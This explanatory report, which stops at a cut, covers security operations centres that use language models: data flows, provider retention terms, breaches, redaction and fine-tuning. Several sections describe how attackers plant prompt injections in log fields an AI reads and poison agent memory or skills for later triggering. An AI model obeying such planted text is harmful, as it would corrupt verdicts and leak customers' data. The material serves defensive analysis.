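# Attacks on security operations centres that use language models: poisoning, context bleed and API exposure

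## How SOCs use language models and where their data goes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations run their own SOC. Others pay a provider, and a provider that monitors several customers at once runs a managed SOC. Since about 2023, many SOCs have started to use large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to produce text in reply to text. The models help analysts sort alerts, understand unfamiliar commands, write up incidents and choose a response.

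A language model is difficult to use in a SOC because attackers write part of its input, through the activity they leave in the logs, and much of the rest is among the most confidential data an organisation holds. Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in a model's training data, retrieved material or stored memory. Context bleed occurs when information from one session, user or customer appears in, or changes, the output for another. API exposure is the disclosure risk of sending confidential data to an outside company's model through its programming interface (API).

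In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew 444 responses, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The question also covered older kinds of machine learning, so at most 79% used language models.

### One alert, from log line to response

A hypothetical managed SOC has 40 customers, whose laptops, servers and network equipment produce millions of log lines a day. This is far more than a language model could practically process, so the SOC's software selects 20,000 lines a day for the model, an average of 500 per customer.

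One of the customers is a clinic whose staff log in from home. At ten past two in the morning, the clinic's remote-access server records a failed login, with the time, the computer's address and the username it supplied. The server sends this record to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the clinic's network, puts them into a common format and checks them against rules. One rule detects an address that fails to log in to dozens of accounts and then succeeds on one. This happens four minutes later, and the SIEM raises an alert.

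An analyst now triages the alert, deciding whether it is harmless, suspicious or an attack, and how urgent it is. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Junior analysts, in Tier 1, triage alerts. Tier 2 investigates the alerts they escalate, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no alert has caught, and Tier 4 manages the centre. The clinic's Tier 1 analyst checks where the address is, who owns the account and what it can access. If the answers look bad, a Tier 2 colleague locks the account and disconnects the affected server from the network, and someone writes a report for the clinic.

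A language model can help at each of these steps. It can turn a plain request, such as every login to this account in the past week, into the SIEM's query language. It can also gather the facts around an alert, suggest a triage label, summarise the incident for the report, and propose a response. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners. One senior analyst wrote that triage time fell from roughly 45 minutes to less than two, though this is one person's unchecked account. Another poster wrote that correcting the model took nearly four times the effort of dealing with the incidents.

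Triage and incident response were the most discussed uses, making up 43% of the posts that discussed a use, but they made up 18% of posts about tools already in use, behind scripts and queries (28%) and reporting (26%). Only five posts described fully autonomous handling. In one, a security chief reported a system that isolates machines and disables accounts by itself.

The closest look at daily practice comes from a single company, the managed security provider eSentire. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 requests that 45 eSentire analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Of these, 31% involved interpreting or writing commands, 22% drafting and editing text, and 11% code and scripts. Analysts asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of requests, according to CSIRO, the Australian research agency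 that reported on the study. The model had no connection to eSentire's systems, so it received only what analysts chose to paste in. Many newer products read the SIEM directly, and their software chooses what data to send to the model thousands of times a day.

### What shapes a model's answer

A language model's weights and context window determine what it produces. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and the context window is all the text the model receives for one answer: instructions, logs, retrieved documents and memory.

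SOCs adapt a general model to their own work in several ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on the organisation's own examples, such as past alerts with the analysts' verdicts. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged; software searches a store of documents or past cases and adds the best matches to the context window. Memory is text that the system saves from one session and brings back in a later one. An agent is a model that can call tools over several steps, for example to query logs or change a firewall, and each result goes into the context window before the next step.

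Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's next action as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

*f* is the model, *p* is the user's request, Tr is the record of what the agent has done and seen so far in this task, and *M* is the agent's memory. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution. For the clinic's alert, *p* might be a request to investigate, Tr collects query results, and *M* holds notes on earlier cases.

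The formula has no term for the source of each input, so a line that an attacker caused and an instruction from the head of the SOC both arrive simply as text. Siu and colleagues therefore add a function that traces each input to its source, and a graph of permissions that records which sources may read or influence which others. They intend the tracing function to specify the information a defence would need, and they accept that a perfect version may not exist.

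### Four paths for SOC data

An attacker can target each term in the formula. Siu and colleagues set aside attacks on training, and the formula does not cover whose computer runs *f*. Once training and hosting are included, SOC data can take four paths: into the model's weights, into a store that the system searches later, into the context window, or out to an outside provider. Confidentiality is compromised when someone learns what they should not, and integrity when someone changes what the model concludes or does.

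| Path | Who can write to it | What can leak | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's maker; whoever supplies or labels fine-tuning examples; attackers whose activity is among those examples | Training text that the model has retained | Both |
| Searchable store | Analysts; the model, when it saves notes; authors of outside threat reports; attackers whose text analysts copy into a case | Cases and notes from other customers or investigations | Both |
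| Context window | Developers and analysts; every tool and document that feeds it; attackers, through log fields | Anything else in the same window | Integrity always; confidentiality too if the window mixes customers or the model can send data out |
| Outside provider | The SOC's software and staff, who choose what to send | Everything in each request | Confidentiality |

**Weights.** When a SOC fine-tunes a model on closed cases, it trains in the analysts' mistakes along with their good judgements, as well as the log text in those cases. Models memorise some training text closely enough for a user to extract it later. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) cites an experiment by Nasr and colleagues, who extracted gigabytes of training data, including personal information, from models in public use. Those were general models, so the result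 points to a risk in SOC fine-tuning but can't be used to estimate how much text a SOC's model would reveal.

**Searchable store.** Stored text can cause harm long after it arrives. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes a two-stage attack in which someone plants content in an agent's session history, memory or reusable skills, and an unrelated request later activates it. Agents that rarely fell for attacks within a single request were still vulnerable to delayed ones, especially through reusable skills. A store can also leak data when nobody has planted anything. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study that traced leaks between users to a pooled search that returned other users' entries. Both findings come from agents in general, but the second applies readily to the invented SOC, where a search for cases like the clinic's could return account names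 from any of the other 39 customers.

**Context window.** *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that the common SOC design copies retrieved logs straight into the context window. Outsiders supply the text in many log fields. In the clinic's log, for example, the attacker chose the username in every failed login. If the model follows text in such a field as an instruction, the attacker's prompt injection has succeeded.

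**Outside provider.** A call to an outside model sends the whole context window, however small the question. The invented SOC could therefore send 20,000 log lines a day, from 40 customers, to another company's machines. eSentire sent its analysts' requests through its own gateway, under terms that required deletion after 30 days and ruled out training on the data. Its policy also barred confidential material, but staff had to apply that policy themselves during investigations. Singh and colleagues print a GPT-4 reply, with the details removed, explaining that a command is trying to log in as a particular user without a password. Commands like this contain names, and an analyst who wants one explained may not remove them first.

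The same data can travel all four paths. On the night of the alert, the SOC puts the clinic's log line in the model's context window, which also sends it to the provider if the model is hosted. The SOC then saves the model's summary in the case store. Months later, a search retrieves that summary into the context window for another customer's alert, and the following year the SOC uses the closed case as a fine-tuning example. Deleting the original log line does not delete any of these copies.

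### Other names for context bleed

"Context bleed" is not a standardised term, so anyone searching the literature or reading vendor documents will need to know the alternatives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "context leakage" for one party's data appearing in another party's context. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) uses "cross-task leakage", such as when a customer-service agent mentions one customer's ticket while helping another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "cross-session data leakage". *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes data leakage across contexts in multi-tenant services, where customers or units share infrastructure but their data must stay separate. A paper whose title begins "No attacker needed", cited in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), uses "unintentional cross-user contamination".

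Most of these terms describe only disclosure. The survey of agent memory uses "cross-session influence and disclosure", which also covers cases where one customer's history changes the verdict on another's alert without revealing any secrets. That case matters to a SOC too, because a wrong verdict can let an intruder stay. "Context leakage" is the term most likely to mislead. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses it to mean that a model's ordinary output reveals what was in its own context, even when only one user is involved. A supplier that reports a test for context leakage may have tested for this or for leaks between users.

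*AgentCollabBench* also separates the reuse of an exact private string from "semantic leakage", where the model conveys the same information in other words. A filter that searches answers for customers' names would miss semantic leakage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes leakage to training. Most models learn from conversations with a single user and never learn to track who may see what, so a model that serves several parties in one context window has no reliable record of which facts belong to whom.

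### What SOC practitioners report

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and red-teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Ten of the 25 worked in managed SOCs. Participants listed possible uses of language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Finally, they rated five risks that the interviewers supplied: invented answers, bias, declining performance, over-reliance by analysts, and data leakage.

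The interviews produced 15 use cases in six groups: security engineering, detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication and knowledge. Incident reports and summaries of threat intelligence (published information about attackers and their methods) ranked high on both impact and feasibility. About half of the participants could imagine a model that finds anomalies in raw logs, but they doubted that it was practical because of the volume of data and because they thought an alarm should not depend on chance. For triage, most wanted assistance rather than automation. A few organisations had gone further, including an international company that already used a model to handle part of its "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places too quickly for a person to have travelled between them.

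Many participants complained of generic answers, and about half blamed the model's errors on missing context. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft without the backup schedule for context. Most participants thought that more context would reduce such errors, but every added detail about a customer's network puts more confidential information in the model's context window. A practitioner in the Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues collected similarly said that the tool needed internal data to be useful, but that giving it access felt like a large risk.

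All but one of the 25 participants distrusted the model providers over data leakage. Some were concerned about misconfigurations. Managers worried about their own staff, and one said employees had forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Engineers worried about leaks between customers. To prevent these, one security chief kept a separate server for each customer, and the language-model tools inherited that separation. Any later addition that combines customers' data, such as a single case memory for all of them, would remove this protection.

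Many participants raised prompt injection and data poisoning, although the interviewers had deliberately left attack techniques off their list of risks. The red-teamers were especially uneasy about tools with wide permissions. One had found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that gave access to every employee's salary data. Another said that attackers follow the data and that most data now passes through a language model. A third warned that attackers can still target a model on the SOC's own server.

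Thurner and colleagues recorded participants' perceptions and did not test any system. The participants are security experts, but many admitted that they do not understand how language models work. They volunteered for a study about language models, most of them work in Western Europe, and giving them a list of five risks may have made those risks seem more important. The paper's reviewers objected that it marks a finding as grounded in experience if even one participant had such experience. Models also improved considerably over the 15 months of interviews, so early judgements that a task was not feasible may be out of date. The study is a fair guide to what SOC staff try, want and fear, but it does not measure how often SOCs leak data or how often attacks on their models succeed.

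Participants' accounts of their own set-ups are more reliable. Nineteen of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC, although almost all participants said that hosting the model on the organisation's own premises would easily deal with the risk of leakage.

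## Choosing where the model runs and what data may leave

Hosting the model on its own premises takes more money and staff than any other option a SOC has. To judge whether it is worthwhile, the SOC first needs to know what data an outside provider would receive, who could read it there and for how long. Providers revise their terms every few months, and the terms below applied in late 2026 unless the text gives another date.

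### What a SOC prompt gives away

When the clinic's analyst asks whether a login in the small hours is an attack, the software attaches the surrounding log lines to the question. Those lines contain staff names, home IP addresses and working hours, as well as the names and internal addresses of the clinic's servers. Some also contain credentials, because administrators sometimes type a password as part of a command and the log records the whole command. A failed-login record can also contain a password if a hurried user typed it into the username box.

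Other parts of the prompt describe the clinic's defences. The alert's ranking depends on whether the server lacks a security update, so the software adds the latest vulnerability scan. It also adds the detection rule to explain why the alert fired, and anyone who reads the rule learns how many accounts an attacker can try before triggering it. Exclusion lists, and notes such as "the backup server sends no logs", show where an intruder could work unseen. These blind spots may take months to close, whereas the clinic can change a stolen password within minutes. During a live incident, the timing of a request also shows that the SOC has noticed the intruder.

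An agent discloses data at more points than a chatbot does. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys privacy in agents that work with data, though not SOC agents in particular. The disclosure points it lists are the queries an agent writes, the results it gets back, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, the notes it saves and its final answer. When a SOC agent asks an outside reputation service about a domain name, even that lookup reveals to the service that the domain turned up in an investigation.

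### One request, from gateway to deletion

Suppose the managed SOC calls OpenAI's API with the default settings. Its software first sends the full text of each request to a gateway, a program that holds the API keys, chooses a model and records spending. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) codes 120 studies of model services by attacker and security goal. It puts gateways and resellers in the same class as the provider because they can also read every prompt and reply. An intermediary can also substitute a different model, and the customer has no built-in way to check which model replied.

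The request then crosses the internet encrypted. For its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests inside the chosen region. OpenAI's servers run the model and may store encrypted intermediate results locally for up to 24 hours so that repeated prompts run faster. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, replies and the results of its automated classifiers. It deletes these logs within 30 days unless it needs to keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

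Some features store further copies. OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for new applications, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns off storage. Uploaded files, searchable document stores and hosted agents' records remain until the customer deletes them.

| Point on the route | What is there | How long | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Full requests and replies, API keys | The SOC or gateway vendor decides | Gateway administrators; anyone who compromises the gateway |
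| Network edge | The decrypted request | While it passes through | Cloudflare, for US and European regional addresses |
| Model servers | The request; encrypted cache | Up to 24 hours for the cache | OpenAI's systems |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, replies, classifier verdicts | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI's reviewers; a court, by order |
| Stored responses and files | Whatever the feature saves | At least 30 days, or until deletion | OpenAI; possibly a thief with the SOC's API key |
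| Outside tools | Whatever the agent sends | The tool operator decides | The tool operator |

Choosing a region gives less protection than customers may assume. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, but offers regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British clinic could store its data in the United Kingdom and have it processed elsewhere. Regional endpoints cost 10% more for eligible models released since March 2026.

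Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two accounts of how long it keeps API data by default. *API and data retention* says the company does not keep conversation content, except for its most capable models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says it normally deletes API users' data within 30 days. A SOC should plan for 30 days of retention unless its contract is clearer.

### What zero data retention leaves out

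Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store prompts and replies after answering. Its machines still process the full text, so the data is still disclosed to the provider, but for less time. OpenAI and Anthropic grant zero data retention to approved customers.

Many useful features fall outside it. OpenAI excludes file storage, document stores, batch jobs, fine-tuning and hosted agents. Anthropic excludes batch jobs, whose data it keeps for 29 days, and code execution, whose data it keeps for up to 30 days. It also warns customers under its older arrangement not to rely on the API to block an excluded feature. A developer who moved the SOC's nightly triage to batch processing could therefore start storing thousands of log lines with Anthropic without seeing an error message.

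Google Cloud customers who want zero data retention have to change several separate settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, supported Gemini models cache customer data for up to 24 hours by default, sometimes on disk, unless the customer turns caching off. One interface also stores conversations unless the developer sets a parameter to stop it. If a SOC lets the model use Google Search, Google keeps the resulting queries for up to three days, and the customer cannot disable this. The signed agreement is therefore weak evidence of what a deployment retains, and a list of the features the software actually calls is better evidence.

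### Malware in prompts and the newest models

Providers look for people who use their models to write malware or break into systems. SOC analysts paste in malicious scripts and ask how an exploit works, so their requests contain much of the same text. None of the four providers' terms specifies how often classifiers flag defensive security work. The rate is probably higher than for ordinary office use, but a SOC can't tell how much higher without a trial on its own cases.

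The consequences of a flag depend on the provider and the contract. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, even under zero retention, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* limits retention of suspicious prompts to ordinary Google models to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers who have negotiated a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, so two SOCs using the same model can have different exposure under different contracts.

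Since June 2026 Anthropic has classed its most capable releases as "Covered Models", which have stricter data retention rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are on general sale, and the corresponding Mythos models, which only approved partners may use. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from all of them for at least 30 days because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. No employee can read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

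Anthropic offers two ways around this rule. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, for "their own internal business applications". A managed SOC that analyses other organisations' logs may not qualify and should check with Anthropic first. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a longer-term option in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans it, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider charges for storage. The SOC would also have to protect the resulting archive of its most sensitive prompts.

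In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI took a different position and promised to keep zero retention available for its most advanced models. It also previewed a similar monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, which reports the type of misuse to OpenAI without showing its staff the text. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models, with written notice. Under one alternative, it keeps encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. Under another, meant for severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it.

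Data retention also depends on where a SOC buys access to the model. When a customer uses Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna models through Google Cloud, Google logs every prompt and reply for up to 30 days unless the model's maker approves an exemption. It applies the same rule to recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so a SOC that joins the programme for its security work accepts logging that other customers of those models avoid. For Fable 5, Anthropic tells customers that retained data stays in Google's cloud, while Google requires them to enable sharing of that data with Anthropic. Both statements could be true if Anthropic inspects the data in place, but a SOC should get written confirmation of where the data goes.

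Safeguards can also limit what a SOC gets for its money. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic can block cybersecurity questions to Fable 5 and route them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about exploits.

### A ready-made product: Microsoft Security Copilot

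Many SOCs will buy a finished assistant instead of calling an API. Microsoft's Security Copilot runs on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts and reads from Microsoft's security products. Microsoft has switched off the standard abuse monitoring of those models for all Security Copilot customers, which removes one way a malware sample might reach a reviewer.

Data can also leave through Microsoft's data sharing, which was on by default for new customers under its terms as of January 2026. Sharing lets Microsoft's staff review prompts and replies to check the product's performance and to build Microsoft's own security models. Shared data may leave the customer's home region, but Microsoft does not pass it to OpenAI. An administrator can turn sharing off during set-up or later. Microsoft's page gives conflicting deadlines for deleting data already shared: within 30 days of opting out in one passage,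 and up to 180 days in another.

When an analyst deletes a Security Copilot session, Microsoft marks the data as deleted and erases it from the live database after 30 days. Backups last about four more days. Separate logs that contain session data remain for up to 90 days, whatever the analyst deletes. If an analyst pastes a live password into Security Copilot, changing the password is the only quick remedy.

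### Exposures on record

Retention matters because courts, attackers and careless staff can all reach data that a provider has promised to delete or protect. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order covered ordinary API customers and most ChatGPT plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. Until OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September, a SOC on default terms could not rely on 30-day deletion, even though it was not a party to the lawsuit.

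In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the exposure. Outsiders could have read the data, but Wiz's discovery doesn't prove that criminals did.

The breach that OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 was narrower. An attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its API website. OpenAI said the stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. An attacker could still use this data to identify the employee who manages a SOC's account and write them a convincing phishing message.

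The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM is the most relevant to SOC design because LiteLLM is a gateway, which developers use to send requests to many providers through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month. A group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The malicious code was not in the project's public source, so reviewing only the source would have missed it. In version 1.82.8, the code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

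eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* traces the break-in to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, and used it to take LiteLLM's publishing credential from the build machine's memory. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the malicious versions of LiteLLM then collected credentials, spread through clusters of servers and installed a lasting back door. Trend Micro argues that AI gateways attract such attacks because they hold so many API keys and cloud credentials in one place.

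A SOC can reduce the damage from a similar attack by installing only versions it has tested, limiting the gateway's keys to model access, and keeping a separate key for each customer. Zero retention also helps, because a stolen key then gives access to fewer stored files. None of these measures protects requests that pass through the gateway while an attacker controls it.

Staff can bypass all these arrangements. Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023 after employees put internal source code into ChatGPT, and Thurner and colleagues heard of a similar workaround in a SOC. Consumer accounts have different terms from business accounts, and the SOC has no record of what staff send through them. An approved tool that analysts find useful probably prevents more of these workarounds than a ban does, although neither example tests this.

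### Redaction and consistent pseudonyms

A SOC can also remove sensitive details before a request leaves its network. Redaction replaces each one with a general label, so every username becomes "USER". This would destroy the evidence in the clinic's alert, because the model would receive dozens of failed logins by "USER" from "ADDRESS" and could not distinguish one outsider who tried 48 accounts from 48 employees who each mistyped a password.

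Consistent pseudonyms solve that problem by giving each value its own label. The model receives records of ADDRESS-1 failing to log in as USER-1 to USER-48 and then succeeding as USER-31, which is a recognisable attack. The SOC keeps the table that links labels to real values and uses it to restore those values in the model's reply. It can also calculate the labels with a keyed hash, which always turns the same value into the same code and which nobody can reproduce without the key. An ordinary hash is not enough for internet addresses, because IPv4, the older and still common format, allows only about 4.3 billion of them, and an attacker could hash every one and look up the match.

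Pseudonyms still remove information that analysts use. The model can no longer infer that two addresses belong to the same part of the network, that an account called "svc-backup" probably runs the backups, or that a web address imitates a bank's with one letter changed. The SOC can work out these facts locally and add them to the pseudonym, as in "ADDRESS-1, foreign hosting company, first seen today". Each added fact improves the answer but also makes the real value easier to guess. Lahjouji and Colaco describe this as a general tension in agents, whose answers become less useful as the system redacts or withholds more.

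The managed SOC must also decide whether to use matching labels across its 40 customers. If it does, the model can link attacks by the same outsider on the clinic and a law firm, but so can anyone who obtains the prompts. A sensible compromise is to use a separate key for each customer's internal names and leave outside attackers' addresses unchanged. Those addresses are rarely customer secrets, although sending them reveals what the SOC has noticed.

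Both methods fail more often on free text than on structured log fields. Software can replace everything in a field labelled "username", but in a note that reads "spoke to the new receptionist, she used her daughter's name again", it has to recognise both a person and a hint about her password. A simple search can find keys from the large cloud companies because they follow fixed patterns, but a password that a person invented can look like any other word. Attackers' commands are often encoded, so any credentials in them stay hidden until someone decodes the text. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports on a model for finding names, bank account numbers and similar details. OpenAI published the model's weights, so a SOC can run it locally before any data leaves. However, a tool that finds names and account numbers would probably leave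 in the sentence about the backup server that sends no logs.

A small error rate becomes significant at SOC volumes. If *N* is the number of lines sent each day, *p* the share that contain a secret and *r* the share of those secrets that redaction catches, the expected number of secret-bearing lines that escape each day is

$$E = N\,p\,(1-r)$$

Suppose, for illustration, one line in 1,000 holds a secret and redaction catches 98% of these secrets. With 20,000 lines a day, 20 contain a secret and an average of 0.4 get past redaction, or about 146 a year. If the misses are independent, at least one secret gets through on about one day in three. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days would hold about 12 such lines at any time. With zero retention it would normally store none, but all 146 would still pass through its machines.

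Misses are unlikely to be independent. If a nightly script includes a password in a form the filter does not recognise, the same password leaks every night. That is better than leaking 146 different passwords, and easier to find in a review of outgoing requests. Raising the detection rate to 99.5% cuts the yearly total to about 37. Sending fewer lines also reduces it, as does changing the scripts that write passwords into logs. Changing the scripts also keeps the passwords out of every later copy of the logs.

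### Comparing the four options

A SOC can call a public API on default terms, call it with zero retention, use a model in a private cloud tenancy or run one on its own machines. Some SOCs combine these options. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed used commercial cloud models, but seven used a private cloud and seven used self-hosted models.

In a private cloud tenancy, the SOC uses a model through its own account with a large cloud company. When the SOC uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to the prompts. If Microsoft's software detects signs of misuse, however, Microsoft may select a sample of prompts for review, first by automated means and then by its employees if necessary. Approved customers can have the storage and human review turned off. Unlike most promises about retention, a customer or auditor can check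 this one in a minute: the account's settings show an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If the entry is missing, logging is still on.

The location setting also needs checking, because Microsoft may process prompts for a "Global" deployment in any region that runs the model, even though stored data stays in the customer's region. Google Cloud hosts several open-weight models (those whose makers have published the weights) for customers who don't want to run one themselves, and leaves prompt logging off by default.

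Price depends mostly on how much text the model reads. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of one. If each of the SOC's 20,000 daily lines needs 200 input tokens, including instructions, and produces 20 output tokens, the SOC would pay $40 a day for input and $20 for output, or about $21,900 a year. An agent that rereads the same material at each of ten steps would raise this to about $153,000. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has already processed, and cut that price by 75% in the same release, which would lower the agent's cost. A cheaper model would lower the cost with or without the agent.

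| Option | Who outside the SOC could read prompts | Cost | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API, default terms | The provider's reviewers and subprocessors; a court, by order | Per token | Newest models on general sale, all features |
| API with zero retention | The provider's systems during processing; reviewers, if the provider keeps flagged text | Per token, plus any storage the customer must supply | No batch jobs, stored files or hosted agents; limits on the newest Claude models |
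| Private cloud tenancy | The cloud company's systems, and its reviewers unless exempted; for some models, the maker too | Per token or for reserved capacity | Wide choice, but the newest models may carry their own retention rules |
| Self-hosting | Nobody, unless an intruder or outside contractor gets access | Hardware and staff, even when alerts are few | Open-weight models only |

The default API is hard to justify for a managed SOC because the same companies offer shorter retention. Zero retention on a model that permits it, or a private tenancy with logging verifiably off, removes most stored copies with little or no loss of quality for triage and reports. The provider can still see the text under either option. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider on their own. Until providers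 offer these protections, the customer has to rely on contracts, audits and limiting what it puts in the prompt.

### What self-hosting solves

If the SOC runs the model on its own machines, its data doesn't pass through a provider. No outside reviewer sees a flagged malware sample, no court order against a model company affects the logs, and no provider can withdraw zero retention from the next release. The SOC can also analyse exploits without an outside classifier blocking the request. Data that a contract or law forbids the SOC to send elsewhere has to be processed this way, so the practitioners who recommended local models were right about that part of the problem.

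A local model is also still a target, as a red-teamer told Thurner and colleagues. The model server collects passwords, vulnerabilities and detection rules from all 40 customers, and it may be on a network that an intruder has already entered. Someone with a stolen administrator account could read its logs directly, but would need a second break-in to read an outside provider's logs. DeepSeek, a specialist AI company, left a database open, and a SOC with one part-time engineer could make the same mistake.

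Self-hosting also leaves a SOC exposed to attacks through the software supply chain. Zhou and colleagues include malicious model files and the programs that load them among the threats to model services, and a SOC that runs its own model has to check both itself. Many self-hosted systems use a gateway such as LiteLLM, and its malicious versions would have run on a private server too. Prompt injection works wherever the model runs, because the hostile text arrives in the logs.

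The decision therefore depends on whether the SOC can protect the server better than a provider would protect its copies of the data. A SOC with engineers on call and data that must not leave has good reason to self-host. A small SOC may be safer with a private tenancy and strict redaction, or with a local model used only for its most sensitive customers. Any SOC that hosts a model should separate the server from the networks it monitors, give it administrator accounts that work nowhere else, delete prompt logs on a fixed schedule, and send the server's security logs to the SIEM, as it would for any other critical system.

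## Deciding whether to train a model on SOC data

An open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card usually triages alerts less accurately than the best hosted models. Fine-tuning it on the SOC's own tickets, logs and analyst verdicts can narrow the gap. But fine-tuning also stores some of that data in the model's weights, where the SOC cannot look up a record, restrict who sees it or easily delete it.

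### What a SOC gains from training

Closed tickets make convenient training examples because each pairs an alert with an analyst's verdict. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier triage system, AACT, that learned from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer a small specialised model: the cost of processing large volumes of security data, and compliance rules that limit where the data can go.

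Training itself can take little time and data. In *OpenSOC-AI*, Garware and Zisad (2026) tuned a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 450 labelled log entries in under five minutes. Its accuracy at naming the type of attack rose from 0% to 68% on 50 test entries. The 0% is misleading because the untuned model wrote free prose, in which the scoring script found no labels. Part of the gain therefore came from learning an output format, which a larger model can usually follow from written instructions. All 500 entries were public or synthetic, so the gain required no confidential data.

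Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives a better estimate of what training on verdicts can achieve, though in a simulated SOC. He tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,208 labelled alerts. On attack types that appeared in training, it wrongly closed 26.9% of attack alerts, compared with 45.2% for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small hosted model. When Canale withheld ten of the 26 attack types from training, the tuned model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from the withheld types and 11% from the others. A second pass through the training data cut these rates to 13% and 2%, but reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts, raised the rate for withheld types to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

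Canale also tested each model as the last stage of a complete detection system, in which fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. The local model missed 15 of them after one training pass and none after two. Gemini 4, a stronger hosted model, also missed none and let through 5.8 false alarms a day, compared with the local model's 10.2, but it missed four of 23 attacks in three later periods. For two simulated days, Gemini cost about $2 and a reserved graphics card for the local model about $190. Training therefore gave SOCs that must keep their data in-house a usable substitute for Gemini, though it cost more and let through more false alarms.

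Choosing a better general model can matter more than training. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 97.1% of alerts from a public dataset, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The test had only 35 alerts, and GPT-5 missed one of the five real attacks. Even so, a SOC should try a stronger model before it trains a weaker one.

### What the training records contain

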